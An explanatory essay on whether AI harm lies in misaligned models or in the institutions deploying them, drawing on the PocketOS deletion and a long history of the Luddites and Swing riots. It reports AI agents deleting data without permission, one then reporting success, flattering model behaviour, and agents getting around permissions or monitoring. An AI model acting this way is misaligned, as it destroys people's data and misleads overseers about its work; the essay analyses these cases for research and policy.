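# Locating AI harm in machines or in the institutions that deploy them

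## The two accounts, and what it means to locate a harm

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system does damage, some people attribute the damage to the system, which did something its makers did not intend. Others attribute it to the organizations that built, deployed and supervised the system, and to the incentives and rules they worked under. The disagreement affects what safety researchers study, what legislators regulate and whom injured people sue. It resembles an older argument about whether the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in England in the 1810s, were fighting the machines or the people who owned them.

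An invented case shows how much the two explanations can differ. A small accounting firm sets an AI agent (an AI model that uses tools over many steps, with little human direction) to tidy its file storage. Halfway through, the storage fills up. The agent has instructions to ask before deleting anything, but it deletes a folder with seven years of one client's records, finishes the job and reports success.

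One account locates the fault in the system. In this account, the model broke an instruction because training had rewarded it for finishing tasks, and it already had that habit when the firm deployed it. It would probably have done the same at another firm.

The version that faults the firm starts weeks earlier. The partners gave the agent an account that could delete any client's files, and they kept the backups on the same drive. They skipped the trial week because a large contract was about to begin. A technician saw the agent empty a temporary folder without being asked and wrote to the partners about it, but nobody replied. A new trainee with that account could have done the same damage.

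Both stories are true, and their facts are consistent. Real cases look much the same. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, an American company whose software handles bookings for car rental firms. *Gone in 9 Seconds*, published by the Australian computing society ACS, reports that PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, said the agent had acted "entirely on its own initiative" after a login problem. He also blamed the coding tool, Cursor, for safeguards that failed. He was most critical of the cloud provider Railway, whose interface let the agent delete a storage volume without confirmation and which kept the backups in that same volume. Others online blamed PocketOS for giving the agent too much access. Crane answered that the agent had found the access by itself.

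### The terms

*Misalignment* means an AI system pursuing aims, or using means, that its developers or users did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's statement of its safety strategy, uses the word more narrowly, for harm that a system causes "knowingly". In the paper's technical sense, a system causes harm knowingly when the reason for its harmful output is intrinsic, meaning that the reason is present in the system or its training and the developers would not endorse it. For example, a model is misaligned if it praises a weak argument because human raters used to reward agreement. But if a model jokes about death to a user without having been told that the user is at a funeral, it has made a *mistake*, because the reason for the harm lies outside the model.

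Shah and colleagues conclude that misalignment is a property of the system itself, so for any given input an examiner need only look at the model, whereas other kinds of risk also require looking at the setting. This boundary is less clear than it sounds, because their intrinsic reasons include faulty training inputs, such as a badly chosen reward, and somebody chose that reward. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, classify the same inputs as development and design choices. One of their examples is the April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI guessed that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, combined to cause the problem. The flattery was both a property of the model and a result of what a company chose to train and release.

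*Misuse* is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. *Accident*, in the literature on AI risk, usually means harm from a system behaving in ways nobody intended, including both misalignment and plain mistakes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, treats alignment failures as accidents but notes that other taxonomies give misalignment its own category.

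*Organizational failure* is harm traceable to how one organization made decisions, set priorities, handled warnings or supervised its work. It need not involve carelessness. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from industrial disasters to AI, describes a model that estimated patients' health needs from their spending on care. Black patients in the United States spend far less than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers were worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure concealed it. Other causes of failure the paper lists include risk-management procedures that staff carry out whether or not they reduce risk, and neglected maintenance.

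*Structural risk* is harm arising from the incentives and relations among many actors, even when none of them intends it or errs. Shah and colleagues classify a harm as structural if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it.

On the *misalignment account*, the main source of severe AI harm is the system's own *dispositions*, the tendencies to behave in certain ways that a model carries from one setting to another. On the *institutional account*, the main source is the organizations, incentives and rules around the system. The institutional account covers both organizational failure and structural risk, which need different remedies, because new management can fix an organizational failure but not a structural risk. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) defends the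 organizational part of this account, arguing that AI developers face the same internal dynamics that preceded the *Challenger* explosion and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, however capable their systems become.

### Accident, misuse and structure

In the late 2010s, most writers on AI risk divided it into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm: the person who misused the technology, or the system that misbehaved. Remedies then focus on that step too, such as ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for culprits. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which assumes that in many situations changing one agent's behaviour would leave the level of risk roughly the same. They compare such situations to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep may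 help more than asking what released the snow.

Structure and technology act on each other in both directions. AI can change the situation in which people make decisions. If better data analysis allowed one state to track another's hidden missiles, the threatened state would have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, and a war could follow in which no AI system failed and nobody misused one. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical parallel is the European railway network of 1914, whose interlocking timetables made mobilization a rapid, all-or-nothing decision. The trains ran as intended. (Historians still dispute how much the timetables contributed to the war.)

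Existing pressures, in turn, affect how people build and run AI. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed brittle vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

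The Uber crash is good evidence that the last step can mislead. It is weaker evidence for structural risk in the strict sense, because a single firm could have left the brake on. By Shah and colleagues' test, the crash was an organizational failure to which market pressure contributed. The missile example passes the test, but its authors acknowledge that it is hypothetical. *How are AI agents used?* (March 2026), a study of 177,000 software tools that AI agents can call on, described structural risks from agents as mostly theoretical.

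Later writers have treated the third perspective in different ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes it as a category, "systemic risks", alongside misuse and malfunctions, but warns that the categories overlap. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written in collaboration with the policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, argues that structure is a way of looking at any risk, not a separate class of risks. If so, it makes sense to ask how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk, but not what proportion of AI risk is structural.

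The AI researcher David Krueger wanted to go further and drop the old pair. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a short post on existential risk (x-risk), Krueger (2023) argued that both words mislead. "Accident" suggests that nobody could have foreseen the harm, which excuses developers who knew of the danger or should have known. "Misuse" suggests that someone wanted the harm, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Krueger expected reckless and negligent deployment by people who accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. The law has terms for this middle ground, which a comment under the *Clarifications* post lists in descending order of blame: intent, oblique intent (the harm was a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of harm), negligence (a chance one should have known about) and accident. The Uber engineers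 look reckless on that scale, though they intended no harm.

Most of the replies to Krueger came from people who also worry about AI. Rohin Shah, later the lead author of the DeepMind paper, pointed out that people call the 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought the word "structural" excused everyone instead, since it implies that no particular person or organization was at fault. Krueger called this a good point. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, wanted to keep distinguishing an AI that does what its designers intended from one that does what they never wanted, because newcomers often assume that all talk of catastrophe is about villains. Rob Bensinger added that debating whether developers are reckless draws attention away from the AI's properties.

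Much of this dispute was about the connotations of a word, and Byrnes eventually agreed that accident and misuse make a poor dichotomy for the gravest risks. But whether an outcome was intended is still a separate question from how much the people behind it are to blame, so we can't tell whether anyone was negligent just from knowing that a system did something nobody wanted.

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, criticised the related distinction between misuse and misalignment in *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024). He observed that as AI systems become agents, misusing one will mean telling it to do something harmful by itself. After that instruction, the events look much like those a misaligned agent would cause, and much of the monitoring needed to catch them is the same. Ngo proposed speaking of "misaligned coalitions" of people and AIs, without asking which of them is in charge. That may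 well suit a security team, but a court, or an engineer deciding whether to retrain the model, still needs to know who is in charge.

### Three questions in one

Asking where a harm lies can mean asking at least three things: what caused it, who should answer for it, and where an intervention would do the most good. Writers on AI risk often treat these as one question. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, combines all three when it sorts risks "by causal responsibility to understand intervention points". It treats misuse, misalignment and systemic effects as the causes, and competitive races and corporate indifference as "amplifiers". That is a reasonable way to organize a chapter, but it makes much of the institutional account secondary before anyone has looked at evidence.

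Epidemiologists face the same problem with disease, where the factor that explains who falls ill may not be the best one to change. *Educational note* (Pearce and Vandenbroucke, 2019) uses the ordinary counterfactual idea of a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. By that standard, most effects have several causes. Phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that damages intellectual development, requires both certain genes and a diet high in the amino acid phenylalanine. Nearly everyone eats such a diet and few people carry the genes, so genes explain virtually all the variation in who falls ill. Yet doctors prevent the illness by changing the diet, because they cannot practically change the genes.

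Something can also cause a harm without being anybody's fault. In Pearce and Vandenbroucke's example, being a woman and working in a sexist organization are both counterfactual causes of earning less than male colleagues, but only the sexism is anybody's fault.

The accounting firm's case divides in a similar way. The deletion had at least two causes, the model's habit of finishing tasks whatever the consequences and the account that let it delete everything. The client hired the firm and will hold it responsible, and the firm may in turn have a claim against the model's supplier if the supplier knew of the habit and didn't disclose it. Nobody can collect damages from the model, however much it contributed. The best intervention may be one made by a company that did nothing wrong. A storage provider that keeps deleted files for thirty days would have made the deletion trivial, for this firm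 and for any other customer. Similarly, after the PocketOS deletion, Railway recovered the data and changed its interface, and one of its engineers said that the same thing could not happen again. The change protects Railway's customers whether or not Railway was the party most at fault.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 specialists over several rounds, finds a related gap between who is exposed to harm and who has to act. Respondents gave primary responsibility for most risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, while the harms fall largely on users and the wider public. The paper describes this as a classic moral hazard, since developers under competitive pressure have reasons to neglect precautions that benefit other people.

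### A two-by-two example

Some people accept all this and still want a number for how much of the harm comes from the model and how much from the institution. Suppose that the chance of a serious loss in a year depends only on the model's disposition and the strength of the firm's safeguards. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Weak safeguards | Strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Badly disposed model | 20% | 1% |
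| Well-behaved model | 2% | 0% |

A firm with a faulty model and weak safeguards runs a 20% risk. If it fixes only the safeguards, the risk falls to 1%, a 95% reduction. If it replaces only the model, the risk falls to 2%, a 90% reduction. So the safeguards "account for" 95% of the risk and the model for 90%, which adds up to 185%.

The arithmetic is correct. The model's disposition alone produces 1 point of risk, weak safeguards alone produce 2, and the remaining 17 arise only when both faults are present. Those 17 points can't be assigned to either fault alone, so any split depends on which fault is removed first. A firm that repairs its safeguards first will credit them with removing 19 points and the new model with removing 1, while a firm that changes the model first will credit it with 18 and the safeguards with 2. Averaging the two orders gives 52.5% for safeguards and 47.5% for the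 model, but neither figure is the effect of any action the firm could take.

Epidemiologists call this quantity the attributable fraction. It is the difference between the overall risk and the risk without the factor, divided by the overall risk. Levine (2006) explains in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* that such fractions usually sum to more than 100% when researchers take causes one at a time, because the same heart attack may be attributable to both high blood pressure and high cholesterol. Levine follows the statistician Oscar Kempthorne in calling it meaningless to divide causation among several factors that act together. In Levine's view, a fraction can be meaningful as a forecast, provided one can name an intervention that would remove the excess risk and change nothing else.

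That condition is hard to meet in an office. Suppose a firm has a badly disposed model but strong safeguards, and its risk of harm is 1%. It then buys a well-behaved model, comes to trust it, and stops requiring confirmation before deletions. Its risk rises to 2%, even though the model is better.

The answer also depends on which firms one studies. Imagine 100 firms, all with weak safeguards, of which 10 use the badly disposed model. The expected number of serious losses each year is 2 among those 10 firms and 1.8 among the other 90, or 3.8 in all. Every difference in risk between firms comes from the model, and a statistician comparing them would find no effect of safeguards, because safeguards do not vary. Yet, as with diet in phenylketonuria, changing the factor that does not vary would prevent most of the harm. Strengthening safeguards at all 100 firms would cut the expected losses from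 3.8 to 0.1, while replacing the 10 bad models would cut them only to 2.

### Evidence that could favour one account

Each account, then, can be a claim about what happens when one fault is present without the other, but not about what percentage of a harm each fault caused. Evidence can count for or against a claim about one fault occurring alone.

The misalignment account gains support if badly disposed models do serious harm despite strong safeguards. If more capable agents learned to get around permissions and monitoring, and the 1% in the table rose to 15%, a firm with both a badly disposed model and weak safeguards would remove only a quarter of its risk by repairing the safeguards. Replacing the model would still remove 90%. The institutional account gains support if well-behaved models do serious harm in badly run organizations. If the 2% in the table rose to 15%, replacing the model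 would remove only a quarter of the risk. Experiments can test these cases by changing the model while keeping the setting fixed, or the reverse.

Comparisons of real firms are harder to interpret. *How are AI agents used?* notes that many agents run on the same models, so one alignment failure spreads to every agent built on them. If all the firms in a sample use the same model, only their management and circumstances can explain why some suffer losses and others do not. The institutional account will look strong in such data even if a better model would have prevented every loss.

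Evidence about where a disposition came from also matters. If careful, unhurried developers produce models with the same bad disposition as hurried ones, the problem lies in the technology or in what anyone currently knows about training it. If only hurried developers produce such models, the problem begins with the organization, and the model's disposition is an intermediate cause. And if every developer that slows down loses its customers to one that does not, the risk is structural, because replacing any single developer will change little.

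Investigators' findings about a single incident depend heavily on what they can examine. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) works through a case of a provider, a client firm and a regulator investigating the same harmful behaviour. The provider, which has the model and its training data, traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples. The firm, which has its own prompts and logs, can show that a suspect document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself. The regulator has none of these and must experiment on a substitute model. It can establish that the behaviour is systematic, but cannot separate causes inside the model from causes in its input.

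An agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for such access. Crane published a written "confession" in which the PocketOS agent listed the rules it had broken. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that change through use, warns that a fluent explanation can omit the stored memory, document or tool output that triggered the action. It cites a study in which poisoned shared memory looked like misalignment. Operators who accept the wrong explanation may retrain a model when they should clean out its memory.

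Ezell and colleagues therefore ask developers and deployers to keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, so that investigators can test rival hypotheses. At the accounting firm, the log would show whether the instruction to ask first was still in the agent's context when it deleted the folder. It would not show why the partners skipped the trial week or what happened to the technician's message. Aviation investigators look for that kind of record, using a scheme with separate levels for supervision and organizational influences. An inquiry that gathers only technical logs will find mostly technical causes. Investigators seldom examine both the model and the organization as closely as they did after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

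## What historians found about the machine-breakers

The word "Luddite" now means someone hostile to new technology. The original Luddites were textile workers in the English Midlands and north who broke machines in organized raids, mostly between 1811 and 1816. They signed their threats with the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. Since 1952 historians have argued that many of them did not oppose machines in general and broke them to force concessions from employers. That argument fits the Midlands well but Yorkshire and Lancashire less well, because workers there wanted particular machines gone.

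### The risings

The attacks began during an economic slump. Britain was at war with Napoleon, and its blockade of the ports he controlled led the United States to close its own ports to British ships in 1809. Exporters of cotton and wool lost a large market. The harvests of 1810 and 1811 were poor, so food became more expensive just as work became scarce. These conditions did not make riots inevitable, as Randall (2006) points out in *'Engines of Mischief'*, but they made the question of machinery urgent.

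In the Midlands, villagers knitted stockings on frames for merchants called hosiers, who paid by the piece. Most knitters rented their frames and owed the rent whether or not they had work. Early in 1811 some of them entered workshops at Arnold, near Nottingham, and took the jack-wires out of certain frames, which stopped the frames without ruining them. On 11 March, after a demonstration in Nottingham, a crowd at Arnold smashed the frames instead. The *Nottingham Journal* reported fifty broken, while Knitting Together's *Luddite frame breaking*, a page on the history of the trade, gives sixty-three, with 200 more across the county in the next three weeks. The hosiers then recommended a return to the old prices, and the summer was quiet. The agreement broke down as trade worsened, and the attacks resumed in November, now with warnings from Ned Ludd. In the story, Ludd was an apprentice who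 was told to "square his needles", meaning to adjust his frame, and flattened them with a hammer. The knitters eventually broke more than 800 frames.

At the start of 1812, the maximum penalty for frame-breaking was fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony. On 14 February the Home Secretary, Richard Ryder, asked Parliament to make it a hanging offence, and the Frame-Breaking Act became law by early March. Lord Byron spoke against it in the House of Lords. George Coldham, Nottingham's town clerk and secretary of the hosiers' association, objected that his informants would stop helping him if their evidence could get a man hanged. The first defendants had broken frames before the Act, so the court sentenced them under the old law, transporting two of them for fourteen years and three for seven. Randall judges the Act useless for securing convictions, though the threat of hanging and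 the arrival of more troops quietened the Midlands.

By then the attacks had spread to the woollen district around Huddersfield, in Yorkshire. Croppers there finished cloth by trimming its surface with hand shears that weighed forty or fifty pounds. In February 1812 they began breaking the shearing frames that mechanized this work. By early April most small workshops had lost their frames or taken them down, which left the large mills as the main targets. On 12 April William Cartwright and a party of soldiers drove off an attack on his mill at Rawfolds, and two of the attackers died of their wounds. Later that month Luddites shot dead another mill owner, William Horsfall. After that they mostly raided houses for guns.

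In Lancashire and Cheshire the machine-breakers mainly targeted steam-powered looms. Large crowds attacked the mills, often in daylight and in the same weeks as riots over food prices. On 24 April a crowd burned down a mill at Westhoughton, near Bolton, that held about 170 looms.

*The machine breakers* (Hobsbawm, 1952) reports that the government sent about 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington had taken to fight the French in Portugal and Spain in 1808. With the local militia, the total may have reached 35,000. Magistrates planted spies and probably tortured suspects. A mass trial at York in January 1813 ended in a series of hangings, three of them for Horsfall's murder. The northern risings were over, but frame-breaking returned to the Midlands in 1814 and 1816.

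### From blind hostility to bargaining

The idea that the Luddites misunderstood their own interests dates from the time of the riots. The National Archives' *Source 4*, a Manchester handbill of March 1812, asks one trade after another what harm machinery has done it. It begins with the coal miners, whose coal fed the steam engines, and points out that engines eat no food.

Victorian admirers of industry described machine-breaking as blind opposition to progress, and this view lasted well into the twentieth century. Hobsbawm, a Marxist historian, opened his essay with a 1950 history, which he considered excellent, that still called Luddism a "pointless, frenzied, industrial Jacquerie" (a Jacquerie is a peasant revolt). He thought two groups had kept this view alive. Defenders of the free market believed that workers had to accept economic truth, while liberals and moderate socialists believed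 that workers gained more by negotiating than by force. Both groups assumed that early workers had merely reacted to misery, without knowing what they were doing.

Hobsbawm replied by looking at what earlier machine-breakers had gained through what he called "collective bargaining by riot". In 1726 and 1727, weavers in the west of England broke into their masters' houses and cut the cloth in the looms, and the dispute ended in something like a collective contract. Northumberland miners burned pit-head machinery in the 1740s and won a sizeable wage rise. Neither group objected to the machinery as such.

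Machine-breaking suited people who worked in scattered cottages and had no strike fund. Strikes were hard to organize, and a hungry neighbour might take over a striker's work, but nobody could work a broken frame. An employer who provoked a riot risked losing his equipment as well as a few weeks' profit. In 1814 the town clerk of Nottingham explained the knitters' tactics in similar terms. One firm employed mostly men who owned their frames, who could hurt it by stopping work. Most other firms rented out the frames and so controlled their workers. He thought frame-breaking was perhaps the most effective weapon against those firms.

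Hobsbawm distinguished wrecking as a form of bargaining from a second kind, aimed at new labour-saving machines, which he argued was rarer and more selective than people believed. Rioters in Lancashire between 1778 and 1780 spared spinning jennies with twenty-four spindles or fewer and destroyed the larger ones, which were suitable only for factories. The silk weavers of Spitalfields in London rioted at different times against machines, people who wore printed cotton, immigrants who worked for less, and wage cuts. Hobsbawm thought they were trying each time to keep their work and their accustomed standard of living.

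E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) put more weight on the state. Thompson wanted to rescue the Luddites and other losers of the period from "the enormous condescension of posterity", and he was wary of accounts in which the steam engine and the cotton mill created a new society by themselves. In a passage that Randall quotes, he places Luddism at "the crisis-point in the abrogation of paternalist legislation", when Parliament was imposing free markets on working people against their will. Some of these laws dated from the sixteenth century. Binfield's *Luddites and Luddism* (2004) lists statutes that barred employers from hiring workers who had not served an apprenticeship, limited how many looms a weaver could possess, and banned the gig mill, a machine that raised the surface of woollen cloth ready for cropping.

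The wool trade is the clearest case of what Thompson described, and Randall studied it in *Before the Luddites* (1991). The croppers had one of the strongest craft unions outside London, and they had the law on their side while the gig-mill ban stood. In 1802 their counterparts in Wiltshire burned the barns and hayricks of unpopular employers and attacked their mills. Manufacturers campaigned for repeal, and Parliament took evidence in 1803 and 1806 before abolishing the old regulations in 1809. Shearing frames had been slowly entering the Huddersfield area for years, but the larger owners installed them in quantity only after repeal.

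Randall argues that riots had once been a rough form of dialogue. Workers combined threats and damage with petitions and talks, and magistrates or Parliament sometimes pressed employers to give way. By 1812 the Yorkshire mill owners had won the argument in Parliament and saw no reason to reopen it. The croppers had nobody left to negotiate with, and their violence grew worse.

These historians had sympathies of their own. Thompson hoped that causes lost in England might still be won in Asia or Africa. Randall later observed that *Captain Swing*, Hobsbawm and George Rudé's 1969 book about the farm riots of 1830, presented the rioters much like the rural rebels of the postwar world. Readers who distrust that enthusiasm can check the historians' accounts against what the Luddites broke and what they wrote.

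### What they broke and what they wrote

Much of the case for the Midlands depends on which frames survived. On the night of 10 November 1811 a party of Luddites attacked the house of a hosier named Hollingworth at Bulwell, and gunfire killed one of them. The rest forced their way in, smashed every wide frame and left the standard frames alone. (They also smashed the furniture, in revenge.)

A standard frame produced a tubular stocking. A wide frame produced flat fabric, which workers cut up and sewed into stockings. Knitters complained that these "cut-ups" were shoddy and gave the trade a bad name, and that hosiers were using barely trained workers to make them. Yet the same knitters had accepted wide frames for years when hosiers used them for pantaloons.

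Even at the time, people disagreed about whether this was a fight against new technology. In November 1811 the *Nottingham Journal* reported that the attackers were breaking frames "of a new construction" which they expected to injure the trade. In December the *Nottingham Review* wrote that the frames were broken "not for being upon any new construction" but because of the worthless goods made on them. The history of the pantaloons favours the *Review*, because the cut-up stocking was new but the wide frame was not.

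The frame-breakers of 1811 had made their living from machines and wanted to go on doing so. William Lee invented their machine, the knitting frame, in the late sixteenth century, and in 1663 Charles II granted the framework knitters' company a charter to regulate the trade. The knitters believed that the charter entitled them to destroy frames that made fraudulent goods. This belief had some basis, because in 1808 the company had won a case in the Court of King's Bench against a man who set up in the trade without being a member.

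The machine-breakers' letters usually stated terms. In March 1812 "Genaral Lud" wrote to the hosier George Rowbottom that nobody in four named villages would take work unless it was "full price full fashion and proper price and size". The writer drew a gallows and warned Rowbottom that if he offered anything else, he would work "this frame" with a rope around his neck. When some hosiers agreed to pay more, the knitters publicly thanked them and listed their firms. Randall takes the list to mean that those firms' frames were now safe. The government also understood the dispute as one over terms. The London Gazette's *A Proclamation*, issued in the Prince Regent's name in December 1811, accused the rioters of trying to make employers accept "certain Regulations prescribed by themselves" about work.

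The Luddites did not always choose their targets so carefully. A reward poster quoted in the National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest* describes masked men who beat a knitter named George Ball and broke five frames in his workshop, "all of which were working at the FULL PRICE". The authorities had an interest in making the attackers look indiscriminate, but local people would have known what rate was paid for work on Ball's frames. By the end of November 1811 the Luddites were also breaking some frames because women worked them, defending a skilled trade partly by keeping other workers out of it.

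The letters also need to be read with some caution. Binfield's edition, *Writings of the Luddites* (2004), was the first collection of texts by the Luddites themselves, and Binfield had to decide which anonymous papers were Luddite. *Binfield, Kevin (ed), Writings of the Luddites* (2017), a review for the British Society for Literature and Science, notes the risk that an editor will select the texts that suit his argument, though the reviewer thought that Binfield dealt with this openly. Anyone could also use the Luddite name. In May 1812 a Gloucestershire clothier received a letter from "E. LUD", written by a fifteen-year-old employee, that demanded better wages, threatened to burn mills with shearing frames and promised to shoot farmers who overcharged for grain.

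### Three regions, three quarrels

Three trades used the name, and they wanted different things.

| | Midlands | Yorkshire | Lancashire and Cheshire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main trade | Framework knitters | Croppers | Cotton weavers |
| Main targets | Wide frames making cut-ups, frames worked below the agreed price | Shearing frames | Steam looms |
| Age of the machine | Old, with a new use | In wide use only from about 1809 | Profitable only from about 1811 |
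| Typical demand | Old prices and properly made stockings | Take the machines down | Take the machines out |
| Legal position | A royal charter of 1663 | Gig-mill ban repealed in 1809 | No charter to appeal to |
| Result | Some higher prices, which did not last | Small workshops gave up frames, large mills kept them | Two factories stopped, no general concession |

Yorkshire is the main difficulty for anyone who wants to say that the Luddites did not mind machines. In Randall's words, the conflict there was "much more directly that of man versus machine". A letter to a Mr Smith near Holmfirth called his shearing frames "detestable" and gave him until the end of the following week to take them down. It named no wage that would have made them acceptable. At Honley another master, James Brook, had already dismantled his new frame for fear of an attack. The Luddites came anyway, smashed the dismantled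 frame and left his other shears undamaged. (They weren't always so precise. At another master's workshop they broke four pairs of shears along with two shearing frames.)

The cotton workers were just as blunt. In April 1812 Thomas Garside, a Stockport manufacturer, received a letter from "General Justice" that gave him seven days to remove his warp-dressing machines, which prepared yarn for the power looms. The writers had considered burning the factory but decided against it because other masters, whom they respected, occupied parts of it. They were still determined to destroy the dressing machines and steam looms, "Let Who Will be the Owners". That statement is hard to reconcile with the view that machine-breakers objected to machines only when the wrong people had them.

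The regions differed because their machines did different things. A hosier could keep his frames and satisfy the knitters by paying the old price for proper stockings, but shearing frames would eliminate the croppers' trade whatever a mill owner paid the people who ran them.

Even so, the machine doesn't explain why the crisis came when it did. As long as the old laws held, croppers could go to court or to Parliament. Small master dressers bought shearing frames reluctantly, under competition from mills that could finish cloth far more cheaply. A master who refused would have lost his business without saving anyone's job for long. The pressure was structural, in that no single employer could have relieved it.

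Binfield goes further, arguing that machinery cannot have been the main cause of the Luddites' anger because the risings stopped while most of the machines were still in place. They stopped after the government lifted its trade restrictions, food prices fell and some employers made concessions. But he also lists spies and soldiers among the reasons they stopped. The Luddites may have given up while still as angry as before, so the timing is weak evidence about what had angered them.

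### How political were they?

Later historians disagree mainly about whether Luddism was revolutionary. Thompson called it "a quasi-insurrectionary movement" that was always close to revolutionary aims. He could point to secret oaths, raids for arms and delegates who travelled between regions. One Yorkshire leaflet of 1812 called on the public to bring down "all Nobles and Tyrants".

Malcolm Thomis doubted nearly all of this in *The Luddites* (1970). He found no solid link between the Luddites and radical politics, and described them as people who broke machinery "as a deliberate, calculated policy". He also wanted to separate them from the food rioters, parliamentary reformers and trade unionists with whom Thompson had grouped them.

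Randall thinks that Thomis drew these lines too sharply. When the framework knitters petitioned Parliament in April 1812 for a law against fraudulent work, they collected more than 10,000 signatures within days, in the same villages where people had refused to betray the frame-breakers. The House of Lords rejected the resulting bill in July. Randall's evidence on the oaths, however, supports Thomis. Craft unions had sworn members to secrecy for decades, in words much like the Luddites', and the man who swore in one government spy at Halifax was an elderly radical hatter with no connection to cropping. John Dinwiddy's study of the northern counties fits both sets of facts. He found that industrial protest and radical politics became entangled in the later stages of the northern risings, but he saw no sign of this in the Midlands.

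Historians still disagree about whom the Luddites spoke for. For the bicentenary, the University of Cambridge (2012) announced research by Richard Jones that questioned whether the rising was the moment when the British working class found its political voice. But neither side returns to the old picture of blind rage at machines, since a calculated policy and a planned insurrection are both deliberate.

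### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Letters and newspaper reports show what the machine-breakers wanted, but they can't tell us how much unrest there would have been without the machines. The best evidence on that question comes from a later, larger rising among farm workers.

In August 1830 labourers in Kent began a wave of riots in the name of another imaginary leader, Captain Swing. More than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties, including arson, looting and attacks on the authorities. In the second half of 1830 the rioters attacked 514 threshing machines. These machines separated grain from its husks, which labourers had until then done by beating it with flails. Threshing provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. Horse-powered machines raised each worker's output about fivefold, and water-powered ones about tenfold.

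Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, asked whether parishes with more threshing machines had more riots. No census of the machines exists, so they searched nearly 119,000 issues of 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned one, usually because a farm was for sale or a manufacturer was listing its customers. They added machines recorded in official surveys of agriculture, then compared the number of machines with the number of riots in each of 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 26.1% in parishes with at least one recorded machine and 13.6% in the rest. After allowing for population density, the share of farm workers, the distance from the first riot and similar differences, each recorded machine was associated with about 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish.

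A correlation like this could mislead in either direction. Farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying machines, which would hide some of the effect. Or something else about a parish may have attracted both machines and riots. The two economists needed a reason for owning a machine that had nothing to do with how rebellious the labourers were, and they used soil type. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which British farmers grew mostly on light soils because heavy clay was hard to work. A modern geological map can therefore be used to predict, roughly, where farmers in the 1820s had reason to buy a machine.

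The calculation compares a parish entirely on heavy soil with one that has none. The heavy-soil parish had about 0.033 fewer recorded machines and 0.214 fewer riots. If soil affected riots only through the machines, then dividing the second number by the first gives the effect of one machine:

0.214 ÷ 0.033 ≈ 6.5 riots.

That is more than fifteen times the simple estimate. Caprettini and Voth attribute the difference to flaws in the simple comparison, including the many machines that were never advertised. Those missing machines may also inflate the larger estimate. Rioters are known to have attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes, about one in nine, had a machine advertised. If the same was true everywhere, there were about nine real machines for each recorded one, and the effect of a single machine would be closer to 0.7 riots, which is still more than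 twice the number in an average parish.

The method also assumes that wheat country was no more riotous for other reasons. Light-soil and heavy-soil parishes were similar in population density, in the share of people who worked in farming and in the amount of unrest before 1830. However, the newspapers yielded fewer than 700 earlier incidents in seventy years, too few to reveal a modest difference in unrest. Still, rioters burned ricks and barns less often in places without threshing machines, which is hard to explain if machines were only a convenient target for anger about something else.

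This is evidence that the machines had an effect, but the effect varied by place. Caprettini and Voth split the parishes at about 74 kilometres from the nearest of fifteen manufacturing centres. The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the nearer half as in the farther one. In the nearer parishes, a labourer who lost his winter threshing could look for work in a town.

Caprettini and Voth then divided the parishes by how much common land had been enclosed, or turned into private property. Many labourers had kept a cow or a few sheep on the commons, and enclosure left them with only their wages. Where more land had been enclosed, threshing machines were associated with markedly more riots. Both comparisons use the simple method, because soil predicts machines too weakly once the sample is split. Caprettini and Voth call the results suggestive. Parishes near towns may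 also have differed in other ways that made riots less likely.

If the pattern is real, the same machine caused much more unrest where labourers had little else to live on. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Voth compared the riots to a forest fire and said that someone is always going to throw a match, so the question is why the forest was dry. The comparison slightly understates his own result, since parishes with more machines did have more riots. Some of the riots needed both the machine and the poverty that enclosure had left behind, so they can't be attributed to either cause alone, as with the overlapping risks in the earlier numerical example.

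Landowners and Parliament carried out enclosure, so it belongs on the institutional side. Nearby factory jobs are harder to classify, since nobody had arranged them for the benefit of threshers. Threshing machines produced the same grain with less labour, and under the arrangements of the time the savings went to landowners and farmers while the labourers' share of income fell.

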